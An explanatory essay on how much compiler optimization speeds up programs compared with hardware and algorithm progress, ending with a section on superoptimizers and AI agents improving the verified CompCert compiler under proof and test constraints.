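More thorough optimization makes compilation slower, and programmers have always complained about this. The first FORTRAN compiler took about a minute to compile a program consisting only of the statement STOP, and beyond that it produced around 100 instructions a minute. One of the first large programs took 20 minutes to compile. Backus and Heising report that the compiler spent ten of those minutes deciding how to use the 704's three index registers, although the program had nothing to put in them and the work didn't change it. A programmer who signed as Bob recalled in an online discussion that FORTRAN H took over half an hour to optimize a program of about 3,000 lines on a large mainframe. The discussion's moderator, who had used a faster machine, didn't remember it being so slow.

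Modern compilers are far quicker, but in two of the version tests, newer versions of LLVM and GCC ran more slowly than older ones on the same computer. The LLVM figures come from Kapoulkine's test at -O2, and the GCC figures come from the generated program that da Silva and colleagues compiled at -O3.

| | LLVM 2.7 to 11 | GCC 5 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Years between releases | 10.5 | 9 |
| Compile time with optimization | +118% | +42% |
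| Compile time at -O0 | +13% | +31% |
| Size of the compiled code | +24% | −10% |
| Speedup of the compiled code | 1.13 | 1.37 |

The small rise at -O0 suggests that most of LLVM's extra compile time went into optimization. For GCC, much of the increase must have other causes, since compiling without optimization slowed down almost as much.

Whether the extra compilation time is worth it depends on how much people run the program between compilations. LLVM 11 took 0.73 seconds longer than LLVM 2.7 to compile the library at -O2, and its code needed about 12% less time to do the same work. The faster code makes up for the delay once it has done work that would have taken the old code a little over six seconds. Finished software reaches that point almost immediately. But a programmer who recompiles after every small change and runs a short test each time may never reach it, and across a large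 program the delays add up to minutes. Compiler developers therefore have to keep compilation at -O2 reasonably fast, which rules out many optimizations that would help a little.

### The economics of a single optimization

Even an optimization that adds little to compile time takes work to build and maintain. Arch Robison, a compiler engineer at Intel, argued in 2001 that many optimizations have too few users to justify their cost in a general-purpose compiler. In 2018, Lopes and Regehr wrote that, apart from Robison's paper, little had been published on the economics of optimization.

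Suppose an optimization takes an engineer six months to write and makes one program in 200 run 5% faster. The average gain over all programs is 0.025%. To raise average speed by 1% a year, a team would have to add 40 such optimizations every year, which would take 20 engineer-years of work, and keep all the earlier ones correct. The same developers also fix bugs, support new processors and language features, and respond to emergencies such as Spectre and Meltdown, two processor security flaws made public in 2018.

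Robison's argument applies best to a company that sells compilers. Customers choose a compiler for many reasons, and the seller earns only a small part of what its users save. Much of the money for GCC and LLVM now comes from companies such as Google and Apple, which run huge amounts of software themselves. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing, a 1% speedup is worth about $10 million a year, enough to pay for dozens of engineers. These companies can afford optimizations that a compiler seller couldn't, although they have the most reason to pay for those that help their own programs. In about 2017, Regehr thought Robison's argument still applied, with some distortion from this kind of funding.

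### Bernstein and Regehr

Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer known for very fast software, went further than Proebsting. In a 2015 talk called "The death of optimizing compilers", he argued that compilers have almost nothing useful left to optimize, because almost all code is either hot or cold. Hot code takes up most of the running time, so it is worth having an expert optimize it by hand, and the expert will beat the compiler. Cold code takes so little time that optimizing it is pointless.

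The argument works well for some programs. Suppose a program spends 90% of its time in a few loops that an expert has already written in machine instructions. If an optimizing compiler makes all the remaining code three times as fast, the running time falls only from 100 seconds to 93.

John Regehr replied to Bernstein about two years later in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*. He agreed that hand optimization is right for some hot code and that plenty of cold code gains little, but denied that nearly all code falls into these two categories. Daniel Berlin, who worked on compilers at Google, had looked at the company's data and disagreed with Bernstein. Svilen Kanev, whose team collected profiles from across Google's machines, agreed with Berlin in the comments and linked to published profiles that were strikingly flat, meaning that no small group of functions dominated the running time.

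One reader concluded from these profiles that about 400 functions accounted for 80% of the running time, or 0.2% each on average. Doubling the speed of one such function by hand would cut the total running time by 0.1%. Cutting it by 10% that way would mean rewriting about 100 functions, while a better compiler could speed up all of them at once.

Another reader objected that any mature program has a flat profile, because programmers have already found and fixed its hot spots. Bernstein could still be right about many new programs, but the objection implies that his description fits a program less well as people put more work into it. Evidence for a sharp division was limited even in Knuth's time. Derek Jones noted in 2004 that programmers often cite Knuth's study for a rule that 10% of the code takes 90% of the time, but only one of its examples comes near that figure. Many are at around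 50% and a few at 70%.

Regehr's other arguments don't depend on profiles. A compiler that makes code 50% faster leaves much less to optimize by hand, which matters because people who can beat a compiler are scarce and expensive, and hand-optimized code costs more to maintain. Optimization also makes programs smaller, which helps on cheap devices with little storage whether the code is hot or cold. LLVM 11 compiled Kapoulkine's library to 215 kilobytes of code at -O0 and 74 at -Os.

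Bernstein's alternative was less extreme than writing everything by hand. His slides quote Knuth's proposal that the programmer write a clear but slow program and then tell the system, step by step, how to transform it. These instructions would supply the information that Knuth's group had found missing. Berlin responded that people had already built such systems and that they had failed. A listener at the talk remarked that a tool for producing fast low-level loops from a higher-level description is itself an optimizing compiler.

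Regehr makes the better case, that optimizing compilers are worth having. Switching off optimization makes typical programs two to four times slower, and few organizations could make up the difference with expert labour. Proebsting, however, asked whether further research on optimization is worth its cost. Regehr answered that only a few thousand people do this work, while nearly everyone who uses a computer benefits. A gain of 1% to 3% a year is hard for any one user to notice, but the total across all users can still be large compared with the cost of employing the people who produce it.

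### Gains that tests on fixed code miss

Part of the benefit of optimization is cheaper programming, which a speedup doesn't measure. The first FORTRAN compiler let programmers produce code as fast as hand-written code at a quarter of the cost, but its speedup by that comparison would have been about 1, or no gain.

Later optimizations can have the same effect. Suppose a programmer can write the code for a task in a convenient style, with many small functions, or in a tedious style that avoids them. Then a new compiler inlines the small functions.

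| Style | Old compiler | New compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Tedious | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Convenient | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |

Old benchmarks use the tedious style, as did programmers who cared about speed, so comparing compiler versions on those benchmarks shows no improvement. The same comparison on convenient code shows a twofold speedup. The program people use takes 10 seconds both before and after the compiler improved, and only the programmer benefits, by being able to write simpler code with fewer mistakes.

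New languages also benefit, because their designers can reuse an existing optimizer, as Rust and Julia do with LLVM. V, a young language, can either compile programs directly to machine code, with little optimization, or translate them into C and pass them to an optimizing compiler. Da Silva and colleagues found that their generated program took about 3,200 seconds when compiled directly and 270 through C. Optimization in the usual sense explains only part of this twelvefold difference. C programs from the same generator ran only 2.8 times as fast at -O3 as at -O0, so V's direct output must be worse than what a mature compiler produces with optimization off.

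Backus believed that efficiency decides which languages people can use. Around 1980 he argued that far more powerful languages would already be common if anyone had found a way to run them fast enough. Proebsting took the opposite view and cited Python, whose success shows that many programmers will accept a slow language. But Python users often leave heavy calculations to libraries written in C or Fortran, which still depend on optimizing compilers.

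Convenient language features can slow a program down even with a modern optimizer. In the same tests, C++ programs that used the language's standard growable lists ran slower than ones that used plain arrays. Ertl's experiment measures more directly how much manual work optimizers have made unnecessary. Ertl took a program from *Writing Efficient Programs*, a 1982 book, and applied the book's improvements to the source code one after another. Together they still made the program 2.7 times as fast with GCC 5.2 at -O3. Only one step, inlining a function by hand, no longer made a difference, because the compiler already did it.

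## Compiler gains beside gains from hardware and from better algorithms

Proebsting ranked compiler optimization low because anyone who wanted a faster program could wait for a faster machine, and because algorithms and design made the big difference. Since about 2004, waiting has helped much less for programs that run on a single processor core. Algorithms and design still make the big difference, though how much a better algorithm helps depends heavily on how much data a program handles.

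### From transistors to speed

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the speed of programs. According to *CPU DB*, the number of transistors in a processor grew by a factor of 16,000, or 47% a year, in the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 chip in 1985.

Extra transistors speed up a program only if designers find a use for them. Designers used many of them for larger caches and for circuits that carry out several instructions at once. By a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, which fits the database's figures, performance rises with the square root of a design's complexity, so 16,000 times as many transistors would make a processor about 126 times as fast. Smaller transistors also switch faster, which brought a further gain by allowing higher clock speeds.

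For decades, transistors used less power as they shrank, so a square millimetre of chip needed about the same power in each generation. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Chips would have overheated if manufacturers had kept raising the clock speed as before, so they put several cores on each chip instead. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) examined SPEC integer results since 1995. The average clock speed rose from 319 MHz for machines tested with the 1995 suite to 2,220 MHz with the 2000 suite, but only to 2,571 MHz with the 2017 suite. The average number of cores rose from 1 to 16.5.

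A program written as one sequence of steps gains little from more cores. Its speed depends on single-thread performance, which is how fast one core runs a sequential program.

### The slowdown in single-thread performance

Single-thread performance grew by about 50% a year in the 1990s and by only a few percent a year in the late 2010s. The table gives growth rates based on SPEC's integer programs.

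| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Textbook chart |
| 1996–2004 | 52% | 1.7 years | *A Look Back* |
| 2004–2012 | 21% | 3.6 years | *A Look Back* |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years | Textbook chart |
| 2015–2018 | 3–4% | 18–23 years | Textbook chart |
| 2017–2025 | 10.5% | 7 years | Shape of Code |

The textbook is *Computer Architecture*, by John Hennessy and David Patterson, and lecture slides from Simon Fraser University reproduce the chart. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, a blog post from 2012, used 5,052 test results from 715 processor models. Its author drew the trend for mainstream processors by eye, but the change is also clear in the test results themselves. A 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from February 2004 scored 8.1, and a 2.9 GHz Pentium from June 2011 scored 31.7, nearly four times as much at a lower clock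 speed. So chip designers were still making individual cores faster after clock speeds stopped rising, though more slowly than before.

Floating-point performance slowed even more sharply, from 64% a year before 2004 to the same 21% afterwards. Around 2012, Bill Dally of Nvidia put recent single-thread growth at only about 5% a year, and a chart by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that performance had started to fall. The blogger could find no other source that agreed with either.

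Figures for the 2020s are less certain. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) gives the 10.5% rate for the 2017 suite. A reader of the same blog estimated in March 2025 that a new high-end PC was about twice as fast as one from 2018, which also works out at 10% a year. Neither figure isolates a single core. Many SPEC scores come from runs with automatic parallelization, and Wang and colleagues found that machines tested this way tended to score higher. The 2012 blog post therefore leaves out the six programs that gained most from parallelization.

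The newest SPEC suite won't settle how fast single-thread performance has grown, because its "speed" tests make more use of multithreading, in which one program runs on several cores (ServeTheHome). Average scores on another benchmark, PassMark, fell in the first two months of 2025, which TechSpot (2025) reported as the first decline in 20 years. But users choose which machines to test and submit, so the average can fall even while new chips get faster. From this evidence, the most reasonable estimate seems to be that single-thread performance has grown by 4% to 10% a year since 2018.

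Much of the recent growth may come from outside the core. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* fitted a model to 9,161 results from the 2017 suite:

score = constant for the processor family × (memory bandwidth)^0.72 × (clock speed)^0.2

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from and write to main memory, varied by a factor of 2.7 between the slowest and fastest machines, enough in this model to double the score. Clock speed varied by a factor of 2.8 but changed the score by only about 22%. The model may overstate the effect of memory, however, because a family such as Intel's Xeon Gold includes several generations of chips, and the later ones have better cores as well as faster memory.

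The blog's rates for earlier periods are much lower than the textbook's, at 26% a year for both the 1992 and 1995 suites. One reason may be that the blog averages many kinds of system, while the textbook follows the leading ones. According to the blog, the average desktop computer in 2025 was over 100 times as fast as the average one in 1992. The first tenfold gain took about 10 years and the second about 20.

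### Twenty-five years at each rate

Scott compared the 2.5-fold speedup that Proebsting's law predicts over 25 years with the gain from hardware. By Moore's law, which he took as growth of 57% a year, a program would run almost 80,000 times slower on a 25-year-old computer than on a current one. Scott concluded that compiler researchers were fighting hardware designers in "a battle" they would "never win".

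The result depends heavily on the rate, as the table shows.

| Source of gain | Rate per year | Speedup after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, Scott's example | 57% | 80,000 |
| One core, 1986–2003 rate | 52% | 35,000 |
| One core, 2004–2012 rate | 21% | 117 |
| SPEC integer scores, 2017–2025 rate | 10.5% | 12 |
| One core, 2015–2018 rate | 3.5% | 2.4 |
| Compilers, Proebsting's rate | 4% | 2.7 |
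| Compilers, range from version tests | 1–3% | 1.3–2.1 |

If Proebsting's law held, better compilers would speed up programs at the same rate as faster cores did in the late 2010s.

From 2001 to 2026, one core became 34 to 54 times as fast, based on each period's measured rate and 4% to 10% a year since 2018. Compilers improving at 1% to 3% a year would have made programs 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast over the same time. The hardware gain is therefore roughly 16 to 42 times the compiler gain, compared with 32,000 times in Scott's example. Most of the difference between the hardware and compiler gains arose before 2012. Since 2015, one core has become 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast, while compilers have added a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

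These figures still overstate the gains from hardware, because SPEC scores also depend on the compiler. Computer manufacturers usually submit results with recent compilers, so each year's rise in scores includes any gain from the compiler. If compilers improved by 1% to 3% a year from 2015 to 2018, chips contributed only 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points of the 3.5% annual growth.

Hardware remains far ahead for programs that can use many cores. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, put the growth of microprocessor throughput, the total work a chip does in a given time, at 40% a year for more than 40 years. The slides attribute this to four changes:

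| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Wider data, from 8 to 64 bits | about 4 |
| More instructions per clock cycle | about 10–20 |
| More cores | about 32 |
| Clock speed, from 3 MHz to 4 GHz | about 1,300 |

Without the 32 cores, the average growth rate falls to between 31% and 34% a year. Even that is an average over four decades, and clock speed, which contributed by far the most, has hardly risen since the early 2000s.

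A program rarely gets the full benefit of extra cores. If a fraction f of its work has to run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n cores, the speedup is

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

Under this formula, known as Amdahl's law, a program that must do 5% of its work in sequence runs 9.1 times as fast on 16 cores as on one. Together with the single-core gains, that would make the program 310 to 490 times as fast as in 2001. Specialized chips widen the gap further for some tasks. Google's first processor for neural networks, in use since 2015, ran a mix of neural-network tasks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor.

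For everyday sequential programs, hardware now improves roughly two to five times as fast as compilers, down from about twenty times. Proebsting's advice to wait for a faster machine still works well for graphics, simulation and machine learning, provided someone has rewritten the program to run in parallel. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008), an early assessment of the change, describes 30 years of growth at 40% to 50% a year, followed by a "radical shift" to parallel programming that passed part of the work of speeding up programs from chip designers to programmers.

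### Dividing the credit between chips and compilers

*CPU DB* also divides the growth in processor performance between faster transistors and better chip design. It estimates how fast an old processor would run with newer transistors by multiplying its clock speed by the ratio of a simple logic gate's delay in the old generation to its delay in the new one. The estimate also assumes a larger cache, so that the processor spends the same share of its time waiting for memory. *CPU DB* attributes the difference between this estimate and a new processor's score to design.

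The two parts are nearly equal. After this adjustment for transistor speed, performance had improved a hundredfold since the 80386, close to the factor of 126 that Pollack's rule predicts. Much of the rise in clock speed also came from designers, who divided the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps. If clock speeds had risen only as much as gate speeds, the processors of 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz.

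The database's makers call this hundredfold gain "microarchitecture/software" because it includes compiler progress. If compilers improved by 1% to 3% a year for 25 years, they contributed a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, and chip design contributed the remaining factor of 48 to 78. Measured in doublings, the compiler's share of the hundredfold gain is between 5% and 16%. At Proebsting's 4% a year, the share would be 21%. It could be larger in SPEC scores because compiler developers tune for SPEC's programs, with libquantum the extreme case.

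No accounting can fully separate compiler gains from hardware gains, because some chip designs worked only with good compilers. In the early 1980s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford built RISC (reduced instruction set computer) processors, which had fewer and simpler instructions than earlier processors. A program needed more of these instructions, but the processor could finish each one much sooner. Engineers at Digital later found that a complex design executed about 75% as many instructions as a RISC design but took five or six times as many clock cycles for each, so RISC was about four times as fast.

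RISC processors did their arithmetic on values in registers, so they depended on compilers to keep the right values there. Gregory Chaitin of IBM developed a new method of assigning registers that made this much easier. An IBM group under John Cocke had already changed its compilers to use only the simplest instructions of an existing IBM computer, and programs ran up to three times as fast on the same hardware.

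The Itanium processor, which failed, also depended on its compiler. Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed it so that the compiler, not the chip, would decide which instructions could run at the same time. It did well on regular floating-point programs but poorly on integer programs, whose branches and memory accesses are hard to predict. Knuth later remarked that the compilers it needed had proved basically impossible to write.

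When two improvements depend on each other like this, the credit each one gets depends on the order of the comparison. Suppose a program has these running times:

| | Old compiler | New compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 100 seconds | 80 seconds |
| New chip | 50 seconds | 25 seconds |

The new compiler gives a speedup of 1.25 on the old chip and 2 on the new chip. Upgrading both gives a total speedup of 4, so the chip's contribution is 3.2 if the compiler is upgraded first and 2 if the chip is, and both answers are valid. Comparing compiler versions on an old machine would therefore give the smaller compiler gain, and comparing them on a new machine would give the larger one.

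### The research effort behind each

Chipmakers needed a growing research effort to keep doubling transistor density. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures this effort as the semiconductor industry's research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014 the effort was about 18 times as large as in 1971, having grown by about 7% a year.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for compilers. Regehr's estimate that a few thousand people work on them gives a rough present level but no growth rate. Intel and AMD have used teams of 500 people to design processors, not counting the people who develop the manufacturing processes and equipment. Compiler research has clearly cost far less than chip research, so compilers compare better with hardware on speedup per researcher than on speedup alone, but calculating how much better would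 require figures for both over the same years.

### One program, made 53,000 times as fast

Proebsting's other reason was that algorithms and design matter more than the compiler. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, gave a well-known example. They started with a program that multiplies two square tables of numbers, or matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns. In C, the core of the simplest version looks like this:

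```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
        for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
            C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j];
```

The calculation takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The Python version took about six hours. It ran at less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's peak speed, according to an estimate in slides from UC Riverside.

The published speedups were a factor of 47 from moving to C and 62,806 from all the steps together, according to *Paper notes* on David Mytton's blog. Tao Schardl, one of Leiserson's co-authors, has given results for a closely related version that separates the compiler's work from the programmer's. The table is based on Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*.

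| Step | Kind of change | Time (seconds) | Speedup from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | – | 21,042 | – |
| Java | Language | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | Language | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Swap the order of the loops | Rewriting | 178 | 6.5 |
| Turn on compiler optimization | Compiler | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| Run the loops on many cores | Rewriting | 3.04 | 18 |
| Divide the matrices into blocks | Rewriting | 1.30 | 2.3 |
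| Let the compiler use more vector instructions | Compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Write vector instructions by hand | Rewriting | 0.39 | 1.8 |

Swapping the two inner loops helps because C stores each row of a matrix in consecutive memory locations. In the simple version, the innermost loop moves down a column of `B`, so each step jumps 32 kilobytes ahead. The processor fetches memory in pieces of 64 bytes, which hold eight numbers, but uses only one of the eight. After the swap, the program moves along the rows and uses all eight. Dividing the matrices into blocks helps in a similar way, because each block is small enough to stay in a cache while the program uses it repeatedly.

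Multiplying the steps of each kind gives a factor of 18 from changing the language, 490 from rewriting and 6 from the compiler's optimizations. Measured in doublings, the compiler's optimizations contributed 16% of the total speedup. This understates what compilers do, because much of the gain from leaving Python came from compiling the program instead of interpreting it line by line. Compilers can also do some of the rewriting, since Intel's compiler reordered such loops by itself in Domke's test.

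On a newer machine, the programmer's advantage was larger. Schardl's block version took 1.09 seconds. Letting the compiler use the widest vector instructions reduced that to 0.82 seconds, a speedup of 1.3. Schardl's hand-vectorized version took 0.052 seconds, nearly 16 times as fast as the compiler's best and slightly faster than Intel's math library.

The compiler had vectorized the loop as written, which reads each partial result from memory and writes it back for every value of `k`. Schardl's version keeps a block of partial results in registers until they are complete. In an example with vectors of four numbers, computing 16 results takes 208 reads and writes with the compiler's method and 88 with Schardl's. Schardl also copied the data into small buffers so that the program would read it in order. The faster program executed 20% more instructions but read from the nearest cache about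 half as often.

Ordinary software is unlikely to see such gains. Few people who need to multiply large matrices would write the Python version, since a library can multiply them in 0.41 seconds on the original machine. The example also suits rewriting unusually well, because nearly all its time goes into one line of code. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues expected future gains from software, algorithms and chip design to be substantial but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Gains from compilers are much smaller, but they reach every recompiled program.

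### How fast algorithms improve

All the steps in Schardl's table perform the same additions and multiplications. A better algorithm reduces the number of operations, usually by more as the problem grows, and no compiler setting has a comparable effect. For example, simple methods of sorting a list of n items take a number of steps proportional to n², while better ones take about n × log n. Ignoring constant factors, the better methods need 100 times fewer steps for a list of 1,000 items and 50,000 times fewer for a million.

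Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured progress in algorithms across computer science. From 57 textbooks and over 1,137 research papers, they collected 113 "algorithm families", which are sets of algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size. They calculated an average yearly improvement for 110 of the families at three problem sizes and compared it with the growth of SPEC integer performance from 1978 to 2017.

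| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware | 25 years at the median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 33 |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 480 |

Even for small problems, the median algorithm family improved at least twice as fast as compilers do. But nearly half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of that 14% solve problems whose first known algorithm took exponentially more steps as the problem size grew and for which someone later found a far better one. A user might see no progress for decades and then a huge jump, so average yearly rates are an even worse guide to any particular year than they are for compilers.

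Counting steps could exaggerate progress if newer algorithms did more work per step or had more overhead. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the full step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the results were nearly the same. The baseline is still a weakness, much as it was in Scott's test, because the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method. Practical programs may never have used it, so part of the measured improvement may never have reached anyone. Mytton also questions how many published algorithms end up in the applications that most programmers write. Much everyday software handles small amounts of data or already uses a good algorithm from a library.

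Progress in algorithms has also slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and smaller shares in later decades. Some algorithms can't be improved because they are already optimal, and researchers may have found the easier improvements first.

A lower operation count doesn't always make a program faster. The simple method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes a number of operations proportional to n^3, and researchers have found methods whose operation counts grow more slowly. But the constant factors in the fastest methods published since 1990 are usually too large for practical use, and Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementations of them. They describe matrix multiplication as an exception to their finding on overhead.

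### Measured progress in solvers

Tests of actual software avoid the problem of constant factors. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at practical tasks such as game playing and found gains from algorithms 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Progress was fairly smooth from year to year, probably because people kept making small improvements to the software. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* treats the similar rates as a coincidence that needs explaining. Part of the explanation may be that people tend to keep careful performance records in fields that are advancing. A sample drawn from those records would leave out the stagnant half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families.

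The most striking figures come from linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule that meets every order. A 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speedup, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The council concluded that in many areas algorithms had improved speed far more than processors had, but Sherry and Thompson point out that this evidence came from a single field.

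In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison of old and new solvers for linear programs and for mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. For comparison, the last row of the table applies the yearly rates from the compiler version tests.

| Source of gain over about 20 years | Speedup | Yearly gain |
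|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% |
| Algorithms, linear programs | 9 | 12% |
| Algorithms, mixed-integer programs | 50 | 22% |
| Compilers, at 1–3% a year | 1.2–1.8 | 1–3% |

The algorithm figures may include some compiler progress, if the solvers' makers built each release with the compilers of its time. Dividing by 1.8 to remove it would still leave speedups of 5 for linear programs and 28 for mixed-integer programs. So Proebsting was right about this kind of software. From 2001 to 2020, solver research sped up the solving of these problems much more than compiler research did, and for mixed-integer problems it also did more than new hardware. The speedups leave out many problems that the solvers of 2001 could not finish in a reasonable time and the solvers of 2020 finished in seconds.

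## Compilers improved by automated search and by AI agents

Compiler improvements speed up programs by only 1% to 3% a year, partly because people find and add optimizations one at a time. In 1979 Christopher Fraser described a tool that found some optimizations automatically. It simulated pairs of neighbouring instructions and, where possible, replaced each pair with one equivalent instruction. Later tools search much more widely. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, now also do some of the work of compiler engineers.

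Automated search and AI agents can make software faster by improving a compiler, choosing better settings for it, or rewriting the program it compiles. An improved compiler can speed up any program recompiled with it. New settings or a rewrite help only one program, so the work must be repeated for the next. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, points out that a model choosing among a compiler's existing options is fairly safe, whereas a model that rewrites code can break it, so its output needs checking.

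### Superoptimizers

A superoptimizer searches for the cheapest instruction sequence equivalent to a given one. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* illustrates this with an inefficient expression for a 32-bit signed integer `x`:

```c
((x << 31) >> 31) + 1
```

The first shift moves the lowest bit of `x` to the top and fills the other places with zeros. The second copies that bit into all 32 places, which gives 0 if the bit was 0 and −1 if it was 1. Adding 1 turns these results into 1 and 0, so the expression extracts the lowest bit and flips it. `~x & 1` does the same in two operations instead of three, by flipping every bit of `x` and keeping only the lowest.

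| Operation | x = 6 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift left by 31 | 0 | −2,147,483,648 |
| Shift right by 31 | 0 | −1 |
| Add 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative: flip every bit of x | −7 | −8 |
| Keep the lowest bit | 1 | 0 |

*Souper* (2017) describes a superoptimizer for LLVM that finds rewrites like this one. It picks a value that the program computes and collects the instructions leading up to it, stopping at loops, at the start of the function and at instructions it can't analyse. It then looks for a calculation that takes less work and gives the right answer for a few sample inputs. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks for an input on which the two versions differ. If the solver finds one, the superoptimizer adds it to the samples and resumes the search. If the solver proves that none exists, the rewrite is correct for every input, which here means all 4.3 billion values of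 `x`. Some earlier superoptimizers only tested their rewrites, which was faster but let errors through.

The rule Souper finds covers only 32-bit numbers and shifts of exactly 31. A person would notice that it works for any width, as long as both shifts are one less than the width and the added number is 1. Another tool, Alive-Infer, can work out such conditions automatically. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses language models to turn single rewrites into general rules.

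Lopes and Regehr proposed connecting these steps in a feedback loop:

1. Compile a large body of code and let a superoptimizer find what the compiler missed.
2. Generalize each rewrite and prove the general rule correct.
3. Write the rules in a simple dedicated language, and let a tool turn them into a fast part of the compiler.
4. Compile the code again with the improved compiler, and repeat until it makes most of the worthwhile rewrites that the rule language can express.

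The loop would help a compiler keep up with new languages such as Rust and Julia, whose programs contain patterns that LLVM's developers hadn't tuned for. It might also reduce bugs. In 2018 LLVM's own rules for small rewrites took up 30,000 lines of C++, and a testing tool had found more bugs there than in any other LLVM file.

Souper, which searches for optimizations automatically, found many that LLVM lacked, and LLVM's developers added some of them by hand. It also made the Clang compiler's executable 4.4% smaller. Searching is slow, but Souper can store its results, and reusing them added only about 10% to compile time in a preliminary test.

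The effect on whole programs is small. *Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) extended the approach to integer and floating-point vector instructions. On an Intel processor, it made SPEC's 2017 programs 1.5% faster on average and 4.5% at most. It sped up a library for arithmetic on very large numbers by 7.3%. LLVM has since adopted several of the rewrites.

A mature compiler gains about 1.5% in 6 to 18 months anyway. Superoptimizers mostly remove waste from short stretches of code. Souper stops at loops and can't handle memory accesses, so it could not have made the loop swap that sped up the matrix program so much.

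### An AI agent improves a verified compiler

The most detailed test of an AI agent as a compiler developer involves CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. The first verified version took about three person-years. Anyone who adds a new kind of optimization must also extend the proof, so even standard techniques take a lot of work to add.

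CompCert's proof is written for Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the compiler and its proof to Lean, a newer proof checker, in about six weeks. One expert supervised many AI agents, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to them gave technical direction.

The team then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours to make the compiler's output faster, once with the Lean version and once with the original Rocq version. Each improved compiler had to keep its correctness proof, pass its tests and stay within limits on compile time. When compiled with Astra's Lean compiler, 29 small programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, and ten inputs for programs from SPEC's 2026 suite ran in 6.9% less. The reductions with Astra's Rocq compiler were 2.3% and 2.2%.

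The table shows the main steps in the Lean version. Times are averages over all 39 tests, relative to the original CompCert.

| Change | Running time | Time saved by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.982 | – |
| Inline small functions that call no others | 0.971 | 1.1% |
| Unroll loops into four copies | 0.935 | 3.7% |
| Inline more functions, replace some branches | 0.922 | 1.4% |
| Path splitting | 0.921 | 0.1% |
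| Reuse values already reloaded from memory | 0.916 | 0.5% |
| Unroll some loops with divisions, reuse more reloaded values | 0.911 | 0.5% |
| Inline functions that call others | 0.902 | 1.0% |
| Instruction scheduling | 0.897 | 0.6% |
| Favour loops when assigning registers | 0.895 | 0.2% |

Inlining and unrolling produced most of the gain. CompCert already had inlining, so Astra mainly had to change the rules for when to use it. Unrolling, path splitting and instruction scheduling were new to the compiler and needed new proofs.

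When two branches of a program rejoin, path splitting gives each branch its own copy of the code that follows. The compiler can then use facts that hold on only one branch, such as a variable being 0. Unrolling also copies code, so Astra wrote one general copying step for both. It proved that copying never changes what a program does, whichever copies the program runs through, so it could experiment with what to copy without writing a new proof each time. Instruction scheduling swaps neighbouring independent instructions so that the program keeps fewer values in registers at once.

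### Baselines and the distance from GCC

The 11.7% figure overstates what Astra added, because the Lean compiler it started from already measured 0.982, or 1.8% faster than the original CompCert. Some of that 1.8% may be measurement error, since the same starting compiler measured 0.968 and 1.004 in tests of two other models, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1. Comparing each model's result with its own starting measurement gives a fairer estimate.

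| Model | Lean, start | Lean, end | Time saved, Lean | Time saved, Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.982 | 0.895 | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.968 | 0.940 | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 1.004 | 0.979 | 2.5% | 1.0% |

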